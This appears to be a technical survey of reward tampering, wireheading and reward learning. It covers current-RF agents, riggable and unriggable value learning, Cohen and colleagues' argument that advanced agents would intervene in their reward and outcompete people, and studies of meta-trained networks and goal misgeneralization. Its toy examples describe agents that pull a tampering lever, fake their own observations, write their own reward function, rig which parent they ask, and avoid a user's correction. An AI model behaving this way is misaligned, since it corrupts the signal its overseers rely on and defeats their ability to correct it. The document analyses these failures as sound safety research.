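In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent judges every future it considers by its current reward function. At time $k$ it therefore maximizes the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ over future states $S_t$, whereas a standard agent would use $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent no longer rates a future higher because a coefficient was flipped. But if the coefficients do change, its later self will use the new ones, so the agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again.

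Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of planning around this time-inconsistency (TI). A "TI-considering" agent predicts that meeting the user would make it gather diamonds later, which its present reward function scores badly. It therefore avoids the user, doesn't visit the coefficient tiles, and gathers rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the coefficient tiles. After the user corrects its reward function, it gathers diamonds.

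The TI-ignoring agent does the intended task without wanting to do what the user intends. At each moment it pursues its current reward function. An observer could accurately say that it gathers whatever the user last endorsed, but endorsement isn't part of its objective.

A direct learner instead treats the intended coefficients as a hidden parameter and the user's correction as evidence about them. It is like the Bayes-adaptive agent that counts payoffs, except that its evidence comes from a user rather than the display. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. It would gain nothing by flipping the coefficient tiles, because that doesn't change what the designers intended.

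| Agent | What it counts | What it does in the grid | Main assumptions behind the safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | reward under the coefficients at each step | sets both to +1 and collects everything | none, since tampering may pay |
| TI-considering | reward under its present coefficients | avoids the user and gathers rocks | private, state-based, uninformative |
| TI-ignoring | reward under its present coefficients | gets corrected and gathers diamonds | private, state-based |
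| Direct learner | intended reward | visits the user first, then gathers diamonds | the same three, applied to the user's data |

"Private" means that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world. This assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, because the agent might then change it to show that it will cooperate. "State-based" means that reward depends on the state and not on the coefficients. "Uninformative" means that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Without this last assumption, a TI-considering agent might alter its reward function to see how the user reacts.

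Under these assumptions, the direct learner's only possible instrumental goal concerning the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. That is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

### Why the agent can't learn what the evidence means

The direct learner never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the user's corrections relate to that reward. The designer has to specify that relation, $P(\text{data} \mid \theta)$. Everitt and colleagues consider this a main difficulty with direct learning, and the lever room shows how serious it is.

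Suppose there is no black lever, and an agent that counts payoffs suspects that someone has crossed the display's wires, so that each pull shows what the other lever would have paid. The agent gives probability $q$ to the wiring being correct, whatever θ is. It pulls red and sees a 1. Either θ is "red" and the wiring is correct, which had prior probability $q/2$, or θ is "blue" and the wires are crossed, which had prior probability $(1-q)/2$. After rescaling, the probability that the wiring is correct is still $q$. More pulls won't change this, because both cases predict a 1 for every red pull and a 0 for every blue pull.

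If $q$ is 0.9, the agent explores because it expects 0.5 from its first red pull and 0.9 from each of nine pulls on the lever the display favors, for a total of 8.6. If $q$ is 0.6, exploring is worth at most 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9, so the agent pulls grey ten times for 6. Two designers who chose these two values would get agents that behave differently forever, and no reading could show that either designer was wrong.

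An agent that counts readings doesn't have this problem, because it observes exactly what it counts. This makes the agent much easier to train, but also leads the agent to pull the black lever.

Designers can base the link on a theory of the user. Everitt and colleagues discuss one proposal, which assumes that the user acts roughly rationally in pursuit of the intended task. But this assumption doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with, since corrupted data needn't look like rational behavior. And if the theory is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative and ignore it.

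Petersen (2020) raises a more general version of this problem in *Machines learning values*, observing that it is unclear how a system could learn its final values, because judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. For the direct learner, the prior and the link from evidence to reward provide that standard, and the agent learns neither from what it sees.

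Another approach, suggested by Bill Hibbard in 2012, is for the reward function to take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations. In a second grid by Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and gets reward for the diamonds it seems to see in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its own view, so it gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. But it can still know where the real diamonds are. The averaged reward $R^+(s,b,a)$ of a Bayes-adaptive agent that counts payoffs also depends on beliefs, so false readings don't raise it.

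This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a belief stored as (0.9, 0.1), which could mean 90 percent confidence in one state under one predictive model and in a different state under another. Retraining the model could then reverse what the reward function encourages. The beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who tries to dry their hair with a pistol because they mistake it for a hair dryer.

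### When the agent can affect what it learns to want

As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, Dewey's proposed agent weights each possible future by the utility functions that would hold if that future came about. In the lever room, the weights come from Bayes' rule and concern a θ fixed before the first pull, but in other applications they could depend on events the agent controls.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that have a reason to manipulate how they acquire values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can learn what that function is but cannot change it. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write a reward function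 that is easy to maximize and put it inside. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about which reward function it should maximize.

To make this precise, let $\mu$ be the environment. A learning process assigns probabilities $P(R \mid h)$ to reward functions after each complete history $h$. Armstrong and colleagues call it uninfluenceable if there is some rule $P(R \mid \mu)$, independent of the agent's actions, such that

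$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Learning is uninfluenceable when the environment determines the reward function, possibly with some randomness, and the agent learns about that function only by learning about the environment. The lever room meets this condition because θ is part of the environment and fixes $R_\theta$.

A weaker condition is that the agent can't change what it will learn on average. A process is unriggable if, from every point in an episode, the mean learned reward function

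$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the average of the possible posteriors over environments.

An example by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the difference between the two conditions. A child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, where the doctor function gives 1.

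If the parents always agree, learning is uninfluenceable, and the child only finds out their shared answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, since the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

Now suppose the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is unriggable, because each career has a half chance whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain of the banker function by asking the mother, or of the doctor function by asking the father. For both results to reflect a fact about the environment, both functions would have to be correct in this same case.

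Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, on a possibly larger set of environments, that gives the same observation probabilities and the same mean reward function after every complete history. Both processes therefore give every policy the same value. In the replacement process for the independent parents, the true reward is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ when both answer "banker" and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ when they disagree, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor functions. After the mother says "banker", these cases are equally likely and average to $R_B$, as required. The child can therefore be described as learning a fixed fact, although nobody would have chosen this fact as the child's goal.

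An agent can take advantage of an unriggable process too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its reward function favors the side it plays. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

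A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. But asking the father would have yielded 10 rather than 9 under the banker function, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a certain loss under some relabeling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

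The parent example was tested on a 4 × 3 grid with agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. If the agent hasn't asked either parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two possible ones.

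The standard agent learns its reward function from whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent uses the reward function it would have learned by first asking the mother, whose answer Armstrong and colleagues treat as correct.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's policy | Value by its own objective | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
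| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent still walks to her and asks, even though it could predict her answer, because its reward function changes only when it asks. The four extra steps lower its score by 0.4. If both parents would say "doctor", asking would leave the agent with the doctor function, which is less rewarding, so it asks neither parent and goes for the money. This scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the doctor function.

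When the parents' answers are independent, the father is closer. The standard agent expects a reward of 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, for an average of 5.2. But in half of all cases the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then gets −0.3 by her standard, which lowers the average to 2.45. The lower average depends on treating the mother as correct. If the father were correct, the same policy would earn the full 5.2.

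Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle much of it in advance. The TI-ignoring agent instead lets the user change its reward function at any time, but doesn't plan for or seek such changes.

### Telling the message from what it refers to

A designer could make learning uninfluenceable and still include the wrong reward functions among the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent that learns about its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can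 refute this.

In the lever room with the black lever, suppose the agent assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that readings count and $1-p$ to the hypothesis that payoffs count, and nothing it sees will change $p$. It can pull red to learn θ, then pull black, then pull the lever with the payoff eight times. This earns 16.5 if readings count and 8.5 if payoffs count, for an average of $8.5 + 8p$. Leaving the black lever alone earns 9.5 either way, so the agent tampers whenever $p$ is above 1/8. Tampering loses 1 if payoffs count and gains 7 if readings count, so even an agent that thinks payoffs probably count may tamper.

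Cohen and colleagues need further assumptions to conclude that a real, highly capable agent would tamper. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Critics answer that an agent can understand where reward comes from without being motivated by it. Alex Turner's well-known argument is that reward is usually not what a trained agent optimizes. But *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes Turner limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which reinforce successful behavior without building a model of the world. One respondent there argues that highly capable agents will optimize for reward unless their designers are very careful to prevent it. *Reward Function Design* points out that many agents judge their plans with a learned value function, which approximates reward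 during training but can differ from it in new situations.

Some tasks require an agent to model reward. To master an unfamiliar video game in a few tries, an agent must work out what scores points, just as the agent in the lever room must work out which lever gives reward. But playing well doesn't show whether the agent cares about the points or about what they represent.

The second assumption is that the agent rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning. A Bayes-adaptive agent does this by definition, but an agent that imitates people might not.

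The third is that the agent has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the message itself is what counts. Whether it has such a bias depends on what it has to model. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than an explanation involving a computer that runs chess games and stores the result in memory. An agent that works in the wider world already has to model computers and people, so the second explanation adds little complexity.

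The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the two hypotheses without giving up much reward. For an agent whose reward is whatever number arrives, tampering is such a test. If its reward came from payoffs, the number shouldn't rise when it tampers, but it does. Short horizons make such tests less worthwhile. With one pull left, even the agent that counts readings gains nothing by pulling black.

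The last two assumptions affect how dangerous the agent is, but not what it is after. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out, which physical containment is meant to prevent. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. These assumptions support the paper's larger conclusion, which the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes as advanced agents outcompeting people for resources such as energy.

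Cohen and colleagues also explain their concerns about each of several possible ways out, including myopia, imitation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. For a Bayes-adaptive agent, I think the third assumption matters most. If the designer sets $p$ to 0, no evidence can raise it, and the agent leaves the black lever alone. But nobody sets $p$ when the prior comes from training.

### How to find where the reward is

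Given an agent's objective, one can locate reward by asking three questions in order.

1. What is the return counted in? Imagine changing the reading while the payoff stays the same. If the agent's score changes, it counts the signal.
2. What is the posterior about? It may concern a fact settled before the agent acts, such as θ, or something that hasn't happened yet, such as what a parent will say.
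3. Can the agent's actions change either one? Gathering evidence doesn't count as a change, since it moves the posterior without moving its expected value. Writing the note in the envelope does.

The agent that counts readings shows why we need to examine an agent's return as well as its learning. It knows from the start that its reward function is the sum of the readings, and it never revises this. It therefore qualifies as uninfluenceable, but it still pulls the black lever.

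The household robot's return may count the actual cooking and washing it does, which leaves no signal to inflate. But its job depends on which room it enters, so it chooses its job when it chooses a room.

The direct learner's return counts intended reward, and its posterior is about what the user intends. Its actions can't change what the return counts or what the posterior is about, as long as the user's intentions stay fixed. If the agent can persuade the user to want something easier, θ is no longer fixed in advance, and the guarantee fails.

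## Checking whether a trained network has this objective

For all the agents so far, someone wrote down an objective, and one can look up what it counts. A trained network comes with nothing of the kind. Its designers wrote an objective for the training process, and that process adjusted the network's weights until it scored well. Whether the network itself now has the objective $J$ is a separate matter, and it is easy to run three claims together:

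- *Selection*: training on many environments favors policies that maximize $J$.
- *Behavior*: a particular trained network acts as a Bayes-adaptive policy would.
- *Computation*: the network works out a posterior over reward functions and chooses its actions from it.

Each claim can hold without the next. Training may favor a policy that a given network never learns. The switch in the lever room acts like a Bayes-adaptive policy, although nobody would say it reasons about θ.

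### Why training favors Bayes-adaptive behavior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report first released in 2019, gives the argument for the selection claim. In each training episode, the training program draws a value of θ, hides it from the network, resets the network's memory and lets it act. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the return. The average return over many episodes is an estimate of $J$, with each environment's share of training serving as the prior $b_0$. So training pushes the network toward the policy that maximizes $J$.

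Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the frequencies in the training episodes already match it. If the inspection reads θ correctly with probability 0.8 and training includes 1,000 rooms, half of each kind, the reading is "red" in 400 of the 500 red rooms and in 100 of the 500 blue ones. Of the 500 rooms with a "red" reading, 400 are red, which gives the posterior of 0.8. The action that earns most on average after a "red" reading is therefore the one a Bayesian would choose, and training can find it by trial and error. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortized, meaning that the work of inference is done during training and the network afterwards needs only its memory of the current episode.

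For a network that predicts instead of acting, the proof is short. Let the penalty for a prediction be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average penalty over training sequences $\tau$ is

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

and it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $P$, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by the prior. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, the best network predicts heads with probability $(n+1)/(t+2)$ after $n$ heads in $t$ tosses.

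Acting is harder to train, because what the network experiences depends on what it does. In the lever room, exploring increases reward only once the network has learned to use what it finds. Until then, the grey lever looks better, and a network that settles on it too soon never learns how a reward from the red lever can guide its later choices. Ortega and colleagues' training recipe starts with nearly random actions and slowly shifts toward those with the highest estimated value, so that the network has time to try the alternatives.

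The argument assumes that the network has enough memory to tell apart the histories that require different actions. The memory needed can be small. Twenty coin tosses have over a million possible sequences, but if only the number of heads matters, the network has to distinguish just 21 cases. In the worst case, where no two histories are interchangeable, the number to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The argument also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

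Finally, the environments must come from the training distribution. Suppose the display is blank and nine in ten training rooms are red. The best policy in training is to pull red every time, since 0.9 is greater than 0.6, and the network will keep doing so in a building where the rooms are evenly split. Its prior is wrong there, and it has no way to detect the error. On inputs that never occurred in training, its behavior depends on how the network generalizes, and the argument can't be used to predict it.

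### Networks that match the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the behavior claim and part of the computation claim on fourteen tasks whose optimal policy they could calculate. In ten of these, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence of coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die, waiting times or draws from a bell curve. The other four were two-lever bandits, with payoffs that were 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities in some tasks and varied around unknown means in others. Every episode lasted 20 steps. They ran training ten times per task, using LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The networks' memory held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits.

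Mikulik and colleagues compared the network's probabilities at each step of the prediction tasks with those of the optimal predictor. For bandits, they compared rewards instead, because a bandit task can have several optimal policies. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum on both measures. Networks trained from different random starting weights behaved somewhat differently early in training but converged on the same behavior. Networks with no recurrent memory, which saw only the last few steps, did much worse when that window was short, as the memory condition predicts.

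The bandit result shows that the networks get as much reward as an optimal agent on these tasks, which is slightly weaker than showing that they choose the same arms. Comparing rewards detects only the deviations that reduce reward.

To compare agents' internal computations, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. They treat an agent as a machine with internal states, where each input moves it to a new state, and the state and input together determine its output. Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N can be translated into a state of M so that, given the same inputs, M moves between the translated states as N moves between the originals, and their outputs match. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

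A network's memory is continuous, so the test has to be approximate. Mikulik and colleagues fed identical inputs to a trained network and to the optimal agent. They compressed the network's memory to the few dimensions the optimal agent needs, and trained a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when they replaced the real states with the translated ones.

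The translation worked well from the trained network to the optimal agent. The network's memory state can be mapped to a state of the optimal agent that gives nearly the same output. In the other direction, implanting a translated state of the optimal agent in the network did not always produce matching outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember more than they need. The optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can map the predictor's single state to both. Ortega and colleagues had expected the extra memory, because nothing in training favors a compact one. The method may also contribute, since it sets the network's remaining memory dimensions to their average values when it implants a state.

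In the bandits, one could often recover the optimal agent's state about as accurately from an untrained network with random weights as from a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect": a large random recurrent network sends almost every input history to its own point in memory. The memory therefore contains the success counts, although the network does nothing useful with them. So finding a posterior in a network's memory is weak evidence that the network uses it. Better evidence is that the network's states and outputs together match the optimal agent's, which Mikulik and colleagues found in one direction for trained networks but not for untrained ones.

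Even a match in both directions wouldn't establish what an agent is pursuing, because the result depends on which histories the test includes. The switch in the lever room has three settings: no pull yet, a 1 on the first pull, and anything else on the first pull. In ordinary play these correspond to posteriors of 1/2, 1 and 0 for "red" and lead to the same pulls as the Bayesian agent's, so the switch passes the test both ways. If the test also includes a history with a blank display, the switch fails, because it moves on to blue while the Bayesian agent stays at 1/2. For the bandits, Mikulik and colleagues used histories that the trained networks had produced, and they say the main difficulty in extending the method to more complex agents is covering the possible experiences.

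### Does counting payoffs amount to representing reward?

In a bandit whose payoffs are 0 or 1, the optimal agent has to remember only how many successes and failures each lever has given. A network that keeps these counts represents reward in a modest sense, because its memory carries information about what each lever is worth and it uses that information to choose. But the coin-tossing network keeps the same kind of count, of heads and tails, in a task with no levers or payoffs. And a network trained to make 1s appear as rarely as possible would need exactly the same counts but would favor the other lever. The preference for 1s is therefore in the part of the network that turns counts into pulls, not in the counts themselves.

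The count also doesn't show whether the network tracks readings or payoffs, because in these bandits the network receives as input the same number that training rewards, and none of the tasks includes anything like the black lever. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) write in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a meta-trained agent acts as if it held probabilistic beliefs about the hidden parameter and may compute them internally, but that "this is, in general, not necessary".

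A designer can build an explicit model of reward into the network. In variBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, a recurrent encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far as input and outputs the mean and variance of a belief about which task the agent faces. A second network, the decoder, takes a sample from that belief and predicts the states and rewards of the whole episode, including steps that haven't happened yet. The policy takes the current state and the belief as input. Zintgraf and colleagues usually train the encoder only on the decoder's prediction errors, so the objective of maximizing return does not shape the belief.

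This makes the computation claim much easier to check. On the grid with the goal in an unknown cell, the decoder's output shows how likely it predicts a reward to be in each cell. These predictions fell to zero for cells the agent had visited and stayed high, if slightly too high, for the rest until the agent found the goal and the belief settled on it. But the decoder learns to predict the reward signal, because that is what the training data contain, so in a room with the black lever it would learn to predict readings of 2.

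The trained agent does not use the decoder. It acts on the belief alone, without converting it into explicit reward predictions. Removing the decoder and its prediction task from the start leaves essentially RL², a recurrent design from 2016 trained on return alone. RL² can also learn approximately Bayes-optimal behavior, although Zintgraf and colleagues found that it scales less well. An explicit reward model can therefore help a network learn this behavior, but the behavior does not prove that the network has such a model.

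Both designs receive the reward signal as an input at every step, in use as well as in training. Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning usually don't. In training, a process called the grader scores the finished answer, but the model receives no score while it is writing or when someone uses it later. It can still adapt, for instance by switching to another approach when a proof runs into a contradiction. But its belief update has no factor for $r$, so it can't be counting rewards when it switches, and all its evidence has to come from other observations, such as the contradiction.

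### The same rewards, different attitudes

One might hope to read a network's objective off the reward function in its training code. Grau-Moya and colleagues show why this can fail. Ordinary meta-learning produces agents that are neutral toward risk, as $J$ requires. They left the rewards alone and changed how the environment responds during training, making each outcome more or less likely according to how highly the agent currently values it. If $T(o\mid a)$ is the ordinary probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the agent's estimate of that outcome's value, the altered probability is

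$$\rho(o\mid a) \propto T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

An agent that maximizes expected return under these altered probabilities values an action at roughly its mean return under the unaltered probabilities plus $\beta$ times the variance of that return. It therefore avoids risk when $\beta$ is negative and seeks it when $\beta$ is positive.

In the earlier blank-room choice, ten red pulls earn either 10 or 0, while an even split of red and blue always earns 5. If we treat each plan as a single action and set $\beta$ to −0.1, the probability of the 10 falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, so the red plan is worth about 2.7 in training and the split is still worth 5. A network trained this way chooses the split, and it still does so in ordinary rooms where the odds are even again.

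Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to unfamiliar situations. They first trained several networks separately on the same tasks. These networks give similar value estimates in situations they were trained on and tend to give different ones elsewhere. Another policy receives these estimates and learns what to do when they conflict. It becomes cautious about novelty if disagreement came with low rewards during its training, and bold if disagreement came with high rewards. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how training generated the agent's experience as well as what it rewarded.

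### Goals left over from training

In all these tasks, the reward function varies between episodes and the agent has to find out which one it faces. Much of reinforcement learning uses a single reward function throughout, which lets a network score well by pursuing anything that happens to coincide with reward. Research on this problem, known as goal misgeneralization, began to grow quickly in 2021 and 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, though its own experiments concern what language models believe about graders. In the example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The selection argument doesn't rule this out, because both policies earn the same return in every environment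 the agent could face in training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such leftovers systematically. Their agents receive an image of an 8 × 8 maze. The reward is 1 for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. The main analysis covered 108 agents, some trained on one goal object and others on two in sequence. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 possible pairs included a color and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

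The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although nothing in training determined how they should choose. For each agent, object scores fitted on some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape mattered more than color. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than it otherwise would have.

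To explain this, Brown and Young model each agent with ten hidden numbers instead of its 4.8 million weights. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features, fastest for the most salient ones, until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this level is 1 and shape gains four times as much value as color.

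| Object | After training on red crosses | After red crosses, then red diamonds | After red diamonds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| Red diamond | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blue cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Blue diamond | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The second stage starts with the red diamond at 0.20, which leaves 0.80 to gain. Part of that goes to "red", so "diamond" ends at 0.64 instead of 0.80. "Cross" stays at 0.80 because no cross appears in the second stage and nothing lowers its value. In this example, an agent whose latest training rewarded only red diamonds still prefers red crosses.

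In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model was fitted only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence of stages, using one type of network and only mazes. Unlike the networks of Mikulik and colleagues, their agents never had to discover the reward function during an episode. The results are good evidence that reward in training can leave an agent with preferences for crosses or for red, but weaker evidence about networks that had to learn what is rewarded in each new room.

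### When thinking about reward wins out

More varied training should make such coincidences rarer. Running to the right stops working once the coin can be anywhere. As environments multiply, fewer features coincide with reward in all of them, and a model that thinks about the reward process itself may gain an advantage. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, turns this idea into a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about the grader or reward process and acts on what it thinks that process rewards, and those that don't. In environment $i$,

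$$\text{expected reward}_i = p_i\,u_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $u_i$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $\ell_i$, the "local skill", is the average reward of the others.

Training can raise all three quantities, but raising one can slow the growth of another. Suppose each is a logistic (S-shaped) function of its own trainable number, and all are equally easy to learn. Gradient ascent then changes the number behind $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)(u-\ell)$ and the number behind $\ell$ at a rate of $(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$. Suppose also that reward-seeking starts out more effective than local skill but very rare, with $p = 0.001$, $u = 0.6$ and $\ell = 0.2$. The rates are then about 0.0004 and 0.16. The number behind $\ell$ grows about 400 times as fast, so local skill can become as effective as reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes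 common.

Training on many environments can reverse the outcome. If a habit of reasoning about reward transfers between environments but local skills do not, the pushes on $p$ add up. In this example, the two rates would start out equal with roughly 400 environments and complete transfer. *Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. This threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is nearly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking was advantageous on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

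These are simulations of the model's own equations, and its assumptions are untested. The model assumes that either route can eventually earn full reward, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the reward-seeking route, and that transfers add together. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing the model on language models in which researchers can set the initial skill gap and the initial rate of reward-seeking.

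A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers across many environments but isn't reward-seeking. I think this is the most serious difficulty for applying the model to Bayes-adaptive agents. The bandit networks of Mikulik and colleagues trained on an unlimited variety of payoff rates and learned one procedure for all of them, which is to keep counts and favor the lever that looks better, allowing for what more pulls would reveal. That procedure transfers as widely as reward-seeking could, but it doesn't involve reasoning about a grader. The model divides all attempts into reward-seeking and local skill, so it has no separate category for a general method of finding out which actions are rewarded. Its definition of reward-seeking also covers seeking reward either for its own sake or for some further purpose, so a high $p$ would not establish a terminal goal.

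When two ways of thinking earn the same reward, the network's initialisation can determine which one training favours. The 2026 post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, analyses a policy that chooses among several options. Training changes the parameter behind option $i$ at a rate of $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward. If two options earn the same above-average reward, the parameter of the more probable one increases faster, so its lead grows.

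Geodesic then applied this to motivations instead of actions. In the simulation, an aligned and a misaligned motivation succeed equally often in training, while an ineffective one usually fails. Three runs began with different shares of the first two. Their success rates in training were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motivation behaved well in unfamiliar situations. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models learn this way. Whatever the details, though, a reward that depends only on behavior can't favor one of two computations that behave alike. In rooms without a black lever, tracking payoffs and tracking readings earn the same reward, and in Geodesic's model training would strengthen whichever the network was already more inclined to do.

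## Finding the rival goals that fit the same behavior, and where they part

A network that plays the lever room perfectly could be tracking payoffs, tracking readings, or doing something else. Each of the following descriptions fits an agent that pulls red first, then stays with red after a 1 and switches to blue after a 0.

- *It maximizes readings.* The agent wants the numbers on the display to add up to as much as possible.
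- *It serves whichever reward function holds.* The agent wants payoffs, and it uses the display only to find out which lever pays.
- *It maximizes one fixed utility over histories.* For example, the first 1 or 0 on the display might mark red or blue as the paying lever for good. The agent then scores 1 for each pull of the marked lever, 0.6 for each grey pull and 0 for each pull of the other colored lever. If nothing ever marks a lever, red and blue pulls score 0.5 each.
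- *It follows a stay-or-switch rule.* The agent has no goal, like the simple switch.
- *It wants something else.* For example, the agent wants to leave the building, and an attendant lets out agents whose readings add up to a high total.

In ordinary rooms, the readings, the payoffs and the marked-lever score are always equal. The sum of the readings and the marked-lever score are both fixed functions of histories, so we can't predict anything from "it maximizes a fixed utility" without specifying which utility.

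### Behavior doesn't fix the beliefs either

One might hope that behavior at least reveals what the agent believes. It doesn't, even if we know that the agent maximizes expected return. Start with a prior $p(\theta)$ and payoffs $R_\theta$. Choose any other prior $p'(\theta)$ that gives positive probability to the same values of θ, and change the payoffs to compensate:

$$R'_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p(\theta)}{p'(\theta)}\,R_\theta(s,a)$$

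Leave the observations alone, so that under each θ the display shows what it showed before. The factor $p(\theta)/p'(\theta)$ is the same for every pull in a given room, so it multiplies the whole return $G_\theta(h)$. The value of any policy $\pi$ is then

$$J'(\pi) = \sum_\theta p'(\theta) \sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\theta)\,\frac{p(\theta)}{p'(\theta)}\,G_\theta(h) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\theta)\,G_\theta(h) = J(\pi)$$

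Every policy keeps its value, including the bad ones, so the two agents agree on how much better one policy is than another.

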